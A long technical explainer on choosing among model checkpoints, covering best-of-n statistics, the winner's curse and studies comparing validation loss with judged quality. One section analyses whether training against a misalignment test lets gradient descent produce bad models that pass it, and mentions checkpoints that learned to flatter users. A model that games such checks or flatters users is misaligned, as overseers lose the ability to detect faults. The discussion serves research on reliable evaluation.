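Many papers treated the formula as exact for language models, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-$n$ can at most return the better output every time, a shift of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. Ties between candidates also weaken selection.

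*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way and also bounds the KL divergence in the opposite direction by $n-1-\log n$, which is 6.7 nats for 10 candidates and 94 for 100. These values are large because selection almost eliminates low-ranked candidates. The best of ten candidates comes from the bottom half of the distribution only once in 1,024 times.

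Picking the best of $n$ can make a given kind of candidate at most $n$ times as likely, because the density $nu^{n-1}$ is never greater than $n$. If 1 percent of candidates have an odd fault and all of them outscore the rest, the best of 10 will have the fault 9.6 percent of the time. If no candidate has the fault, the winner won't either. Gradient training has no such limit, because it can produce behavior that was absent from every earlier checkpoint.

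### Checkpoints from the same run

All these figures assume independent candidates. Checkpoints from one run share their data, their seed and much of their history, so their scores tend to be alike. Suppose every pair of candidates has a correlation of $\rho$. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing Procedures for Correlated Normal* (2023) shows how to split such scores into a shared part with variance $\rho$ and independent parts with variance $1-\rho$. Selection can't change the part that all the candidates share, so the winner's expected advantage shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m(n)$. For 30 checkpoints, this gives:

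| Correlation between checkpoints | Winner's advantage (standard deviations) | Equivalent number of independent candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.04 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | About 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | Fewer than 2 |

Using a single value of $\rho$ is a simplification, since neighboring checkpoints usually resemble each other more than distant ones. This simplification also suits SFT better than RL. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that RL is so unstable that one checkpoint can do well while another from a nearby step does poorly.

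A developer can do little to fix a behavior that all the checkpoints share by choosing among them. For example, if the training data taught every checkpoint in a run to flatter users, picking a different one will barely help.

A different effective count applies when a developer wants to know whether the recipe itself is good. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, shows that correlated trials provide a limited amount of evidence about what they have in common. At a correlation of 0.1, even 1,000 trials provide only about as much of this evidence as ten independent ones. The best score is not limited in this way, and at the same correlation the best of 100 candidates is about as good as the best of 70 independent ones. A wide search can therefore find an exceptional candidate while providing little evidence about the recipe that produced it.

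### How searches add up

Candidates trained with new seeds, data mixtures or learning rates have less in common than extra checkpoints do, so they widen a search more. The best of 20 independent runs should be 1.87 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.44 for the best of 30 checkpoints with a correlation of 0.5.

Repeating the search at every release has a larger effect. Animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic. To predict how selecting for one trait will change another, *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* multiplies the change in the selected trait by the genetic correlation between the two. *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory* sets out how the responses add up over several stages.

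Suppose a developer keeps the best-scoring of 10 candidates at each release and builds the next 10 from the winner, by training it further or using it as the teacher. If the new candidates vary as much as the old ones, a trait that has a correlation of 0.3 with the score moves another 0.46 standard deviations each time. After five releases and 50 candidates, it has moved 2.3 standard deviations, which would take tens of trillions of candidates in a single search.

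The calculation depends on how much each new model inherits from the ones selected before it. A team that starts again with new data and a new teacher will carry over little of the shift, except through any training recipe it reuses.

### Noise in the score

A score can mislead because the developer measured it on too few examples. Suppose true quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, and measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. On average, the winner's score overstates its quality by

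$$m(n)\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

If true quality varies by 1 point and the noise by 2, the highest-scoring of 10 models will appear to be 3.4 points above average but will really be only 0.7 above. The rest is luck. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

In a severe case described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, the team picked checkpoints using 36 questions. With that many questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. When they retested with 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The version they had judged best of its family was still the best, but the first test had exaggerated its lead. Chang and colleagues also found that gains in SFT mostly disappeared on new test items.

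Human votes are also noisy. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. Given the margins of error on the two copies, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high by luck alone.

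Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that noise can also make the chosen model worse. They generated 1,000 small datasets and gradually tuned a classifier's settings on each to reduce its cross-validation error, which estimates performance by testing on examples held back from training in turn. The estimated error kept falling, but the true error rose after the first 30 to 40 steps because the later adjustments fitted chance features of the sample.

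A flexible classifier with a separate setting for each input was significantly better than a simpler version on only one of 13 standard datasets. On the heart dataset, the flexible version improved the selection score from 42.6 to 37.0, where lower is better, but raised the error rate on new data from 16.7 to 22.8 percent.

Cawley and Talbot argue that when choosing a model, low variance in the score matters at least as much as lack of bias. A score that is wrong by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly. This is an argument for using validation loss, which is usually steadier than accuracy on a small benchmark.

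Serious damage from noise seems to be rare. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed seven published collections of searches over training settings. In about 60 percent of the searches that had found a measurable improvement, the final pick was no worse on test data than any setting the search had favored earlier. In about 10 percent, it was worse than the setting the search had started from.

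When the real differences are small, though, even mild noise can change a paper's conclusions. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) compared two ways of distilling ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks. One method matched the teacher's output probabilities and the other its internal features. The first version of the paper used the test set to choose the settings and checkpoints. For the second version, Yaşar chose them with 5,000 images held back from training and repeated the final runs with five seeds. Every baseline fell by roughly 0.2 percentage points, the largest gain from distillation shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points, and the ranking of the two methods reversed.

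Yaşar first blamed a programming bug for feature matching's poor results, but a controlled rerun with and without the bug found no measurable difference. He now attributes the larger gains in the first version to selection on the test set, and the reversed ranking to both that selection and the use of single seeds. The explanation is plausible, since the standard error of a 95 percent score on 10,000 test images is 0.22 points, about the size of the change. But the second version also used more seeds and new teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The remaining gains are also uncertain, because none of the eight comparisons with a baseline stays significant after correction for multiple tests.

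These students' average agreement with their teachers ranged only from 95.3 to 95.5 percent. A ranking by this imitation metric would have mostly reflected noise, so it would have been little help in choosing between them.

### A score that measures the wrong thing

More validation examples reduce noise, but they can't turn a measure of resemblance into a measure of quality. Suppose a perfectly measured imitation score would have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and three quarters of the variation in the measured score is noise. The correlation the developer actually gets is

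$$0.6\times\sqrt{0.25}=0.3$$

Using four times as many examples raises this to 0.45, and sixteen times as many raises it to 0.55. No number of examples can raise it above 0.6.

The *selection regret* is the quality lost by keeping the candidate with the best metric score instead of the highest-quality candidate. In the normal model, it averages $(1-r)\,m(n)$ standard deviations of quality. With a correlation of 0.3, the average regret is 1.08 standard deviations for 10 candidates and 1.76 for 100. Training more candidates raises the average quality of the one selected, but it raises that of the best candidate by more, so the regret grows.

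This kind of error is harder to notice than noise because measuring the checkpoint again with new questions doesn't reveal it. A lucky checkpoint's score will drop when the developer does this, but one that won by copying the teacher's formatting will score well again, since the new reference answers have the same formatting.

### A relation that breaks at extreme scores

The formula $r\,m(n)$ assumes that quality keeps rising with the score at a constant rate. A correlation calculated from ordinary candidates is weak evidence about whether this holds for the most extreme ones, which selection picks.

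For illustration, suppose a candidate with a score of $z$ has quality

$$q=0.5z-0.15z^2$$

Quality rises with closeness to the teacher up to a score of about 1.7 and then falls, perhaps because the closest candidates start to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Across all the candidates, score and quality still correlate at 0.92, which most developers would consider very good. The table compares the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above the average candidate, with what a straight line would predict from the same correlation.

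| Number of candidates | Prediction from a straight line | Actual quality with the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.98 | 0.32 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 makes the pick worse, even without noise. Singh and colleagues quote the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Training against reward models is the best-known example in AI. The problem is likely to matter less among the checkpoints of a single run than in a broad search or over several releases, because a few nearly identical checkpoints seldom include an extreme one.

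### Selecting with a test or training against it

AI safety researchers disagree about whether using a test to choose between finished models is just a milder form of training against that test. They are concerned about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but the reasoning applies to any fault that is hard to see.

The argument that selection makes a sharp difference uses the example of a developer whose training runs produce a good model 10 percent of the time. A test correctly classifies 90 percent of good models and 90 percent of bad ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are good and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are bad, and 90 of those pass too. Half the models that pass are therefore good, compared with one in ten before the test. Since 18 percent of models pass, the developer must train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

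Now suppose the developer adds the test to the training loss instead, and that for every bad model that fails, a small change in the weights would produce a bad model that passes. Gradient descent is good at finding such changes, so nearly every model will pass. Only 10 percent of them will be good, which makes the test useless. Selection avoids this because the models were trained without any pressure to pass.

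One objection is that the numbers overstate how much selection helps. If only 1 percent of models are good, and good models are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being good. Defenders of selection concede that although it improves the odds by the same factor whatever the starting point, a model that passes is still unlikely to be good if good models are very rare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that if training keeps producing misaligned models, an accurate test will keep failing them, and a developer racing its competitors may be tempted to train against the warning signs. Removing only the models with visible faults may also leave those whose faults are harder to detect.

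The example also assumes that each training run is an independent attempt. If the runs instead share a method that either always works or never does, with a 10 percent chance that it works, a developer who keeps training until a model passes will eventually get a pass either way. The final model then has only a 10 percent chance of being good, the same as after training against the test. However, that chance changes once the number of earlier failures is known. It is 50 percent if the first attempt passes, 10 percent after one failure, and about 1 percent after two. Real runs lie between fully independent and fully shared, and checkpoints from one run are probably close to the shared case, so it is important to record the failures as well as the model that passed.

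Other researchers point out that training on a test can be worthwhile even though it makes the test worse at telling good models from bad ones. If training raised the share of good models from 10 to 60 percent, the developer would have a 60 percent chance of getting a good model even if every model then passed the test. Using the test only to select models would give a 50 percent chance.

### When the score was also the training loss

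The argument for selection works best when the test measures something training didn't optimize. Validation loss after SFT doesn't, because it is the training loss computed on new examples. Held-out examples can still help identify a model that memorized its training answers. They are much less useful for filtering out a habit that lowers the loss on both training and held-out examples, because training has already pushed every candidate toward that habit.

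In the terms of the example, bad candidates now pass nearly as often as good ones. Suppose 10 percent of candidates are good, and a loss threshold passes 95 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones. A candidate that passes then has a 12 percent chance of being good, barely more than the 10 percent it had before the test. If a habit like the copying seen in Wang and colleagues' editing model let 90 percent of bad candidates pass but only 60 percent of good ones, passing would actually lower that chance, from 10 percent to 7.

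Only part of the argument therefore applies to validation loss. Selecting by it adds little pressure compared with thousands of gradient updates, and can't make any kind of candidate more than $n$ times as likely. But this mild pressure doesn't show that the test is still informative, because training has already made it much less so.

The same is true of any score that matches the training objective. After on-policy distillation on reverse KL, a low reverse KL is weak evidence that a student is good, as the looping students showed. A measure that training didn't use, such as task success or human judgment, should be more informative.

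Even that measure loses value if developers keep adjusting their recipe to improve it. Schneider and colleagues describe earlier work on two kinds of overfitting. One comes from picking the final winner, and the other from a search that learns from its previous scores. In that work, larger validation sets reduced the first kind, but the second could persist. A team that checks the scores, changes the data mixture and trains again is running a search of the second kind by hand.

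## Comparing the lowest-loss checkpoint with the best-judged one in language models

Several teams have tested whether validation loss is a good guide to quality by saving checkpoints throughout a training run and having the answers from each one judged. Most found that the best-judged checkpoint came later in training than the one with the lowest loss. Few of these teams used human judges, and most relied on an AI judge or an answer key. However, one large comparison with an AI judge found that lower loss usually went with better answers.

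### Human ratings that improved as the loss got worse

The best-known case is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. Validation loss rose after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human preference ratings. The team therefore chose the fine-tuned model with the highest reward-model score on held-out prompts instead of the one with the lowest validation loss.

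This result is the most relevant one for a developer about to start a human feedback stage, because the judges were people. About 40 contractors did the labeling, and any two of them agreed on roughly 73 percent of comparisons. But Ouyang and colleagues describe the finding in a single sentence, without ratings for individual epochs, so readers can't tell how much better the later checkpoints were or whether the ratings peaked well before epoch 16. The reward model used to make the final choice was also a rough substitute for the contractors. Similar models predicted the preferences of labelers outside their training group 69.6 percent of the time.

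Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) met the same problem with a much smaller dataset in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs and found that perplexity did not correlate with the quality of the model's answers. Instead, they picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. The prompts had no reference answers, so the team had to read the model's answers to judge them.

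To check their impression, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT grade answers from different points in training. The grades rose along with perplexity on held-out text, though a developer who selects by loss would expect the opposite. The evidence about LIMA's checkpoints therefore comes from the researchers' own reading and an AI judge. Crowd workers later compared the finished model with five others on 300 prompts and rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. They didn't compare LIMA's checkpoints with each other, so their ratings don't show whether the team chose the right epoch.

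Some of the researchers had also written the 50 prompts and 200 of the training answers, so whoever picked the checkpoint probably shared the taste of the people who wrote part of the data. Even so, the checkpoint they preferred was not the one closest to the reference answers.

### What the lowest-loss checkpoint would have cost

Later papers measured the difference in judged quality between the two checkpoints. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo list the skills a helpful assistant needs, then write questions and answers that each combined a random pair of them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 of these examples and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from a strong reference model. After a correction for answer length, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, from epoch 2, had a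 win rate of 16.5 percent, compared with 29.77 percent for the one from epoch 11.

That difference is large enough to change the paper's conclusion about its data. The same Mistral model reached 11.1 percent when trained on about 5,000 random examples from Alpaca, an older synthetic dataset. The model trained on the new data beats that score by almost 19 points at epoch 11, but would have beaten it by about 5 at epoch 2. The Alpaca model might also have scored lower if its checkpoint had been selected by loss.

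Kaur and colleagues chose epoch 11 by testing checkpoints on 100 held-out questions, with the same grader they used for the final test. A checkpoint could therefore have done well on both tests because of qualities that the grader rewards but people would not. One hundred questions are also too few to separate epoch 11 from epoch 10, though they are enough to reject a very poor checkpoint. On questions like these, the model's win rate against GPT-4 approached 50 percent, and with 100 questions such a rate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

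Scoring answers against a key keeps a grader's preferences out of the comparison. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* describes training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. The model could search Wikipedia up to four times before answering. It learned from demonstrations by a much larger Qwen model, the teacher, which provided one to four for each of 1,000 questions. The team trained for three, five or seven epochs, saved a checkpoint after each epoch and tested it on 3,000 other questions. They measured validation loss on the teacher's demonstrations for another 818 questions.

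In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the first epoch had the lowest loss. The most accurate checkpoint in those runs always came from the third epoch or later. Selecting by loss would have cost between 2.1 and 6.7 percentage points of accuracy, with a median of 3.9. Two of the seven-epoch runs show the pattern:

| Demonstrations per question | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 7 |
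|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45.4% | 49.3% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| Four | 50.0% | 50.7% | 52.1% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 53.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so most differences among the later epochs are too small to be meaningful, but the first epoch's lower accuracy is real. The gap also appears when the first epoch is compared with the last epoch instead of the best one. In all 12 runs trained only on full demonstrations, the last epoch was more accurate than the first, by 1.6 to 6.6 points.

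The first checkpoint did worse partly because it had not trained for long. The loss had started to rise before the model had finished learning the task. With one demonstration per question, an epoch was only 46 updates, and the last epoch beat the first by at least 5 points. With four demonstrations per question, an epoch included more updates, and the last epoch's advantage shrank to between 1.6 and 3.9 points.

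### Is any rule better than keeping the last checkpoint?

A rule that beats selection by loss can still be a waste of effort if it does no better than keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no measurement. Chang and colleagues made this comparison across their 75 SFT runs, which produced 1,038 checkpoints. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and were trained to answer math or commonsense questions, and their answers were scored against answer keys.

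A run's best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss reduced accuracy by an average of 0.76 points compared with using the last one (95 percent confidence interval, 0.22 to 1.32 points).

Chang and colleagues also tried two selection rules based on the answers each checkpoint generated. The first chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers on held-out questions. The second, *checkpoint agreement*, needed no answer key. It identified the answer given by the most checkpoints in the run for each question, then chose the checkpoint that gave those answers most often.

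They tested all the rules on 60 of the math runs and then on 12 new commonsense runs, for which they had fixed the procedure before training began. They also retested 12 of the existing runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with more than three times as many validation examples. The table gives each rule's gain over the last checkpoint in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

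| Rule | Math, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 new runs | GSM8K, 12 runs, larger validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to +1.36) |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to +1.34) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) | +0.03 (−0.28 to +0.39) |

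In the first two groups, both answer-based rules clearly beat selection by loss, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Neither clearly beat the last checkpoint in any group. The intervals include a small gain over the last checkpoint, so choosing a checkpoint may still help, but any gain in the math runs was probably less than half a point. Selection by loss may not always be harmful, since its disadvantage in the last column was small and uncertain.

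In the math runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 raised the accuracy of the checkpoints picked by answer-based rules by roughly 0.3 points. The accuracy of those picked by loss rose by only 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is what one would expect if loss picked poorly mainly because of what it measures, not because of noise. In the commonsense runs, more data improved the loss-based picks by 0.42 points, but the interval was too wide to tell whether the gain was due to chance.

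Chang and colleagues found that choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy could gain little of the 3.5-point spread. They split each run's test questions into two random halves and found the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by an average of 1.33 points on the same half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, with an interval that included zero. They repeated this for 200 splits of each run, using each half in turn to choose the checkpoint.

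The two halves were the same size and the chosen checkpoint was the same for both, so the difference of about 1.3 points comes from judging the checkpoint on the same questions used to select it. Chang and colleagues call this effect *same-item optimism*, and the difference directly measures the winner's curse. Checkpoint agreement showed a smaller effect of 0.31 points. That rule does not use the correct answers, but it still led to a checkpoint that suited those questions.

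This test weakens any claim that a particular middle epoch was best, including claims in studies that reject loss as a selection criterion. It weakens the HotpotQA result less, in which the median advantage of the last epoch over the first was also 3.9 points. Always keeping the last epoch is a fixed rule, so it can't benefit from lucky scores.

The last checkpoint is a sensible default only if the run ends well. In the runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the learning rate fell steadily, which lets a model settle toward the end of training. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that runs with a constant, very high learning rate finished between 1.7 and 5.0 nats above their own lowest loss. A rise of 1.7 nats multiplies perplexity by more than five. Validation loss is a good way to detect this kind of breakdown, even if it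 can't pick the best of several healthy checkpoints.

### Where lower loss did go with better answers

O'Neill and colleagues at the company Baseten also report the strongest evidence in favor of validation loss. They trained 224 models on four tasks from business customers, starting from either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. Each model made a single pass through 5,000 examples. Some runs updated every weight, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Within each combination of base model, task and method, only the learning rate and batch size varied.

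An AI judge, GPT-5.5, graded 200 answers from each trained model using an evaluation Baseten had built with the customer. Lower loss tended to go with better grades for both models and both training methods. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38, for Qwen with every weight updated, to −0.88, for Qwen with LoRA, where −1 would mean that ranking by lowest loss and ranking by best grade gave the same order. The correlation was negative in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and task.

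How much quality a developer would give up by selecting on loss depends on where in that range the recipe falls. Under the normal model used earlier for selection regret, the selected candidate would be on average about 0.2 standard deviations worse than the best of 20 if the correlation were 0.88, and about 0.9 worse than the best of eight if it were 0.38. The candidate counts match the 20 LoRA runs and eight full-weight runs that O'Neill and colleagues planned for each task and model.

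The study's design made the candidates easier to rank than they would usually be at the end of a project. The LoRA learning rates differed by a factor of 100, so some candidates had barely learned the task and others had nearly broken down. O'Neill and colleagues excluded four models whose answers often failed to end. In the two combinations where loss gave no useful ranking, the eight candidates had similar losses, which is the more likely situation for a developer choosing between good checkpoints. The team also measured loss and judged quality on the same 200 examples, which probably made the correlations somewhat stronger than separate validation data would have.

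Loss predicted judged quality poorly across model families. O'Neill and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models before any fine-tuning and found a weak overall correlation of −0.35 between loss and judged quality. On agent tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but received lower grades. Their different tokenizers may explain part of this, but a developer who ranked both families together by loss could still have chosen a Llama model with lower grades.

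The training data may also have strengthened the correlation between loss and the judge's scores. A model drafted each of Baseten's reference answers, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised the answer until it passed. Only passing answers entered the dataset, and GPT-5.5 later graded the trained models on the same criteria. A candidate with a lower loss was therefore closer to answers that had already met the judge's criteria. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the judge's scores as a measure of how well a model fits the task as specified. The correlations do not show that people would have preferred the lower-loss models.

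### The same tasks with more epochs

The paper's epoch study, which used the same four tasks and judge, is the most informative part for reconciling these results. The team trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. With 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case and then rose. On the harder tasks, it ended 40 to 120 percent above its minimum.

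The judged scores did not fall as the loss rose, though such a rise would normally make a developer stop training. O'Neill and colleagues describe the scores as holding or rising through eight epochs, and elsewhere as not improving. The safest reading is that the extra epochs made little difference to performance on the trained task.

Other abilities did decline. The team also gave the models IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions that a program can check automatically, such as a required format. The 8-billion-parameter models scored about 0.78 before fine-tuning. When the Qwen model was trained on the customer-support task with every weight updated, it scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Scores fell with additional epochs in about half the cases, most steeply on tasks that involved following detailed instructions.

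Stopping at the lowest loss would often have been a good decision here, but for a reason the loss did not measure. A judge who looked only at support answers would have seen no harm in the eight-epoch model, but a customer who later changed the instructions might have noticed the harm immediately. How well the lowest-loss checkpoint is judged therefore depends on the range of requests used to test it.

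Models with nearly equal losses can also behave very differently. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen on the support task for eight epochs twice, once with a falling learning rate and once with a constant one. The validation losses were 0.14 and 0.13, respectively. The model with the lower loss scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the other, and also did worse on the support task. This single pair of runs shows that a model with lower loss can perform worse, but not how often that happens.

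### Why the studies disagree

In the two Baseten experiments, loss was useful for comparing learning rates but misleading for comparing numbers of epochs, although the tasks and grading criteria stayed the same. This rules out the simple explanation that loss works with some judges and fails with others. In all the studies where loss failed, the candidates had made different numbers of passes through the data. InstructGPT trained for 16 epochs and LIMA for 15. Judging from the dataset and batch sizes, most of Chang and colleagues' math runs made about three passes, and the longest made about nine.

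When a model sees every example once, a lower held-out loss mostly means that it has learned more from the data. Repeated passes let it memorize the wording of particular answers and become too confident about its own choices elsewhere. In the HotpotQA runs, the validation loss jumped each time the model began another pass. To separate the effect of repetition from the amount of training, O'Neill and colleagues replaced two passes through 5,000 examples with one pass through 10,000, and made similar swaps at higher budgets. These swaps lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16 percent. Longer training on new examples did not raise the loss.

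An overconfident model can still write good answers, because a judge sees the text it samples and not the probabilities behind it. Suppose that answers are 200 tokens long and an early checkpoint has a 0.5 percent chance at each token of making a mistake that ruins the answer. About 63 percent of its answers will contain at least one such mistake. If a later checkpoint has become more decisive and cuts the chance to 0.1 percent, only 18 percent of its answers will be ruined, though the change lowers its loss by just 0.004 nats per token.

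Now suppose that at one token in 50, the reference answer uses a good wording that neither checkpoint favors. The early checkpoint gives this wording a probability of 10 percent and the later one gives it 1 percent. This difference adds 0.046 nats per token to the later checkpoint's loss relative to the early one's. The later checkpoint's loss is now about 0.04 nats higher, although more than twice as many of its answers are sound. The committed student in the earlier example also had a high average loss because it gave almost no probability to one of two good answers.

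The decoding method affects how much the choice of checkpoint matters. The HotpotQA tests sampled each token from the model's full set of probabilities, so a more confident model would make fewer stray errors. Chang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so greater confidence in a token that already ranks first doesn't change the output. This may partly explain why selecting by loss lowered scores by a median of 3.9 points in the HotpotQA runs but by less than 1 point on average in theirs, though the tasks and training data also differed. Testing the first HotpotQA checkpoint at a lower sampling temperature, which favors the likelier tokens, would show how much of the gap comes from stray errors.

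The later checkpoint's higher loss partly reflects a real narrowing in the range of answers the model gives. A judge who reads one answer per prompt cannot see this narrowing, even though a human feedback stage may need the lost alternatives.

A lower loss is also more likely to mean better answers if every reference answer would satisfy the judge, as in the Baseten data. In the HotpotQA runs, the team trained on the teacher's demonstrations without removing those that ended in a wrong answer. A student could therefore match its teacher more closely by learning some of the same mistakes, which would earn no credit when scored against the answer key.

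Good reference answers do not by themselves make the lowest-loss checkpoint the best-judged one, however. The Baseten reference answers had all passed the judge's own test, yet loss rose over extra epochs while the judged scores held up. InstructGPT found a similar pattern with human judges. Its reference answers came from the same team of contractors that supplied the preference ratings, so they should have reflected the raters' standards fairly well, but the raters still preferred models trained long past the point of lowest loss.

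## Comparing the metric's pick with task success in robots and interactive agents

Developers can compare a robot's imitation score directly with task success, because a robot told to put a ball in a basket either does it or doesn't. The raters who preferred InstructGPT's later checkpoints were comparing pieces of writing, and people can disagree about which of two answers is better. The gap between imitation score and actual performance also tends to be wider for robots. A robot's *policy*, the model that turns camera images and joint positions into actions, is scored on states that a human demonstrator reached, but in a *rollout*, where the policy controls the robot, it has to act in states that its own earlier actions created.

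Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one in 1,000 of the demonstrator's states, and the task takes 600 decisions, or 30 seconds at 20 decisions per second. Scoring on a recording is a form of teacher forcing, which returns the policy to the demonstrator's path after every step, so the expected number of mistakes is 0.6. In the worst case, though, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere no demonstration covers, and every later action is wrong too. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and $T$ decisions, the expected number of wrong actions in a rollout is then

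$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]$$

In this example it is about 149, nearly 250 times the number on the recording. As long as mistakes are rare, the sum is close to $\varepsilon T^2/2$, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples it. Real policies usually do better because they can correct some slips, such as drifting a little to the left on the way to an object. But testing a policy on a recording of good demonstrations can't measure how well it recovers.

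### The lowest-loss checkpoint

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much task success drops when a policy is chosen by validation loss. They trained policies on simulated tasks that ranged from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it, and ran 50 rollouts for each checkpoint they tested. The lowest-loss checkpoint succeeded between 10 and 100 percent less often than the best one. Picking the final checkpoint, which worked about as well as any rule in Chang and colleagues' language-model runs, reduced success by a similar range.

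Some of this gap is the winner's curse. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50 percent, the best one in testing would still appear to succeed about 65 percent of the time, and a typical pick would look 23 percent worse than the best one. Luck is much less likely to explain the top of the range, where the chosen checkpoint never succeeded. Testing every checkpoint on a physical robot would have taken too long, so the team used the final checkpoint for those experiments, even though its simulations had shown that this rule works poorly.

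### Agents that people played with

DeepMind found the same problem when people judged its agents. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), its Interactive Agents Team trained agents in the Playhouse, a simulated house with randomly arranged rooms, furniture and toys. The training data was nearly three years of recorded play between pairs of people, in which a "setter" gave instructions or asked questions and a "solver" responded. The agents learned to imitate the solver. People then played with them as setters and judged whether the agents had succeeded.

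The team compared agents trained to the end with agents whose training stopped at the lowest validation loss, and human judges rated the early-stopped agents worse "without exception". Drastically overfit agents could perform better, and some design changes improved the log-probability of human actions but made the agent worse. Larger models did better with people even though their validation loss was about the same. This study and InstructGPT are among the few cases in which people judged models trained past the point of lowest loss.

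According to the same team's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), log-probability was a poor guide partly because it counts a null action, in which the agent does nothing, as heavily as a grasp. Null actions outnumbered real ones in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the team's earlier work in a simpler environment, and Playhouse solvers were idle 69 percent of the time on average.

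The step that decides whether the task succeeds barely affects the score, as with the deciding digit in a long math solution. An agent that almost never grasps at the right moment can still score better than other agents by predicting the null actions slightly more confidently.

Live evaluation avoids this problem but is slow. The team used about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. People also tended to give easier instructions to less capable agents, which made their scores harder to compare.

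### Letting the agent finish a recorded scene

The team's solution was the *Standardised Test Suite*, which starts from a recording but then lets the agent act for itself. The researchers chose ten scenes in each of 16 categories from a month of human play that they had kept out of training. For each scene, the software replays the opening and makes the agent repeat the human solver's actions. At a set point, such as just after the setter says "take the ball from the shelf", the agent takes over for a fixed time. The software records ten continuations per scene, or 1,600 per agent. Human annotators watch the videos and mark the moment when the agent first succeeds or fails. An agent's score is the share of continuations in which it succeeds.

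Annotators can skip through a video and don't have to think of instructions, so the suite took less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation did. Its rank correlation with success as judged in live play was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks with automatic scoring and 0.46 for log-probability.

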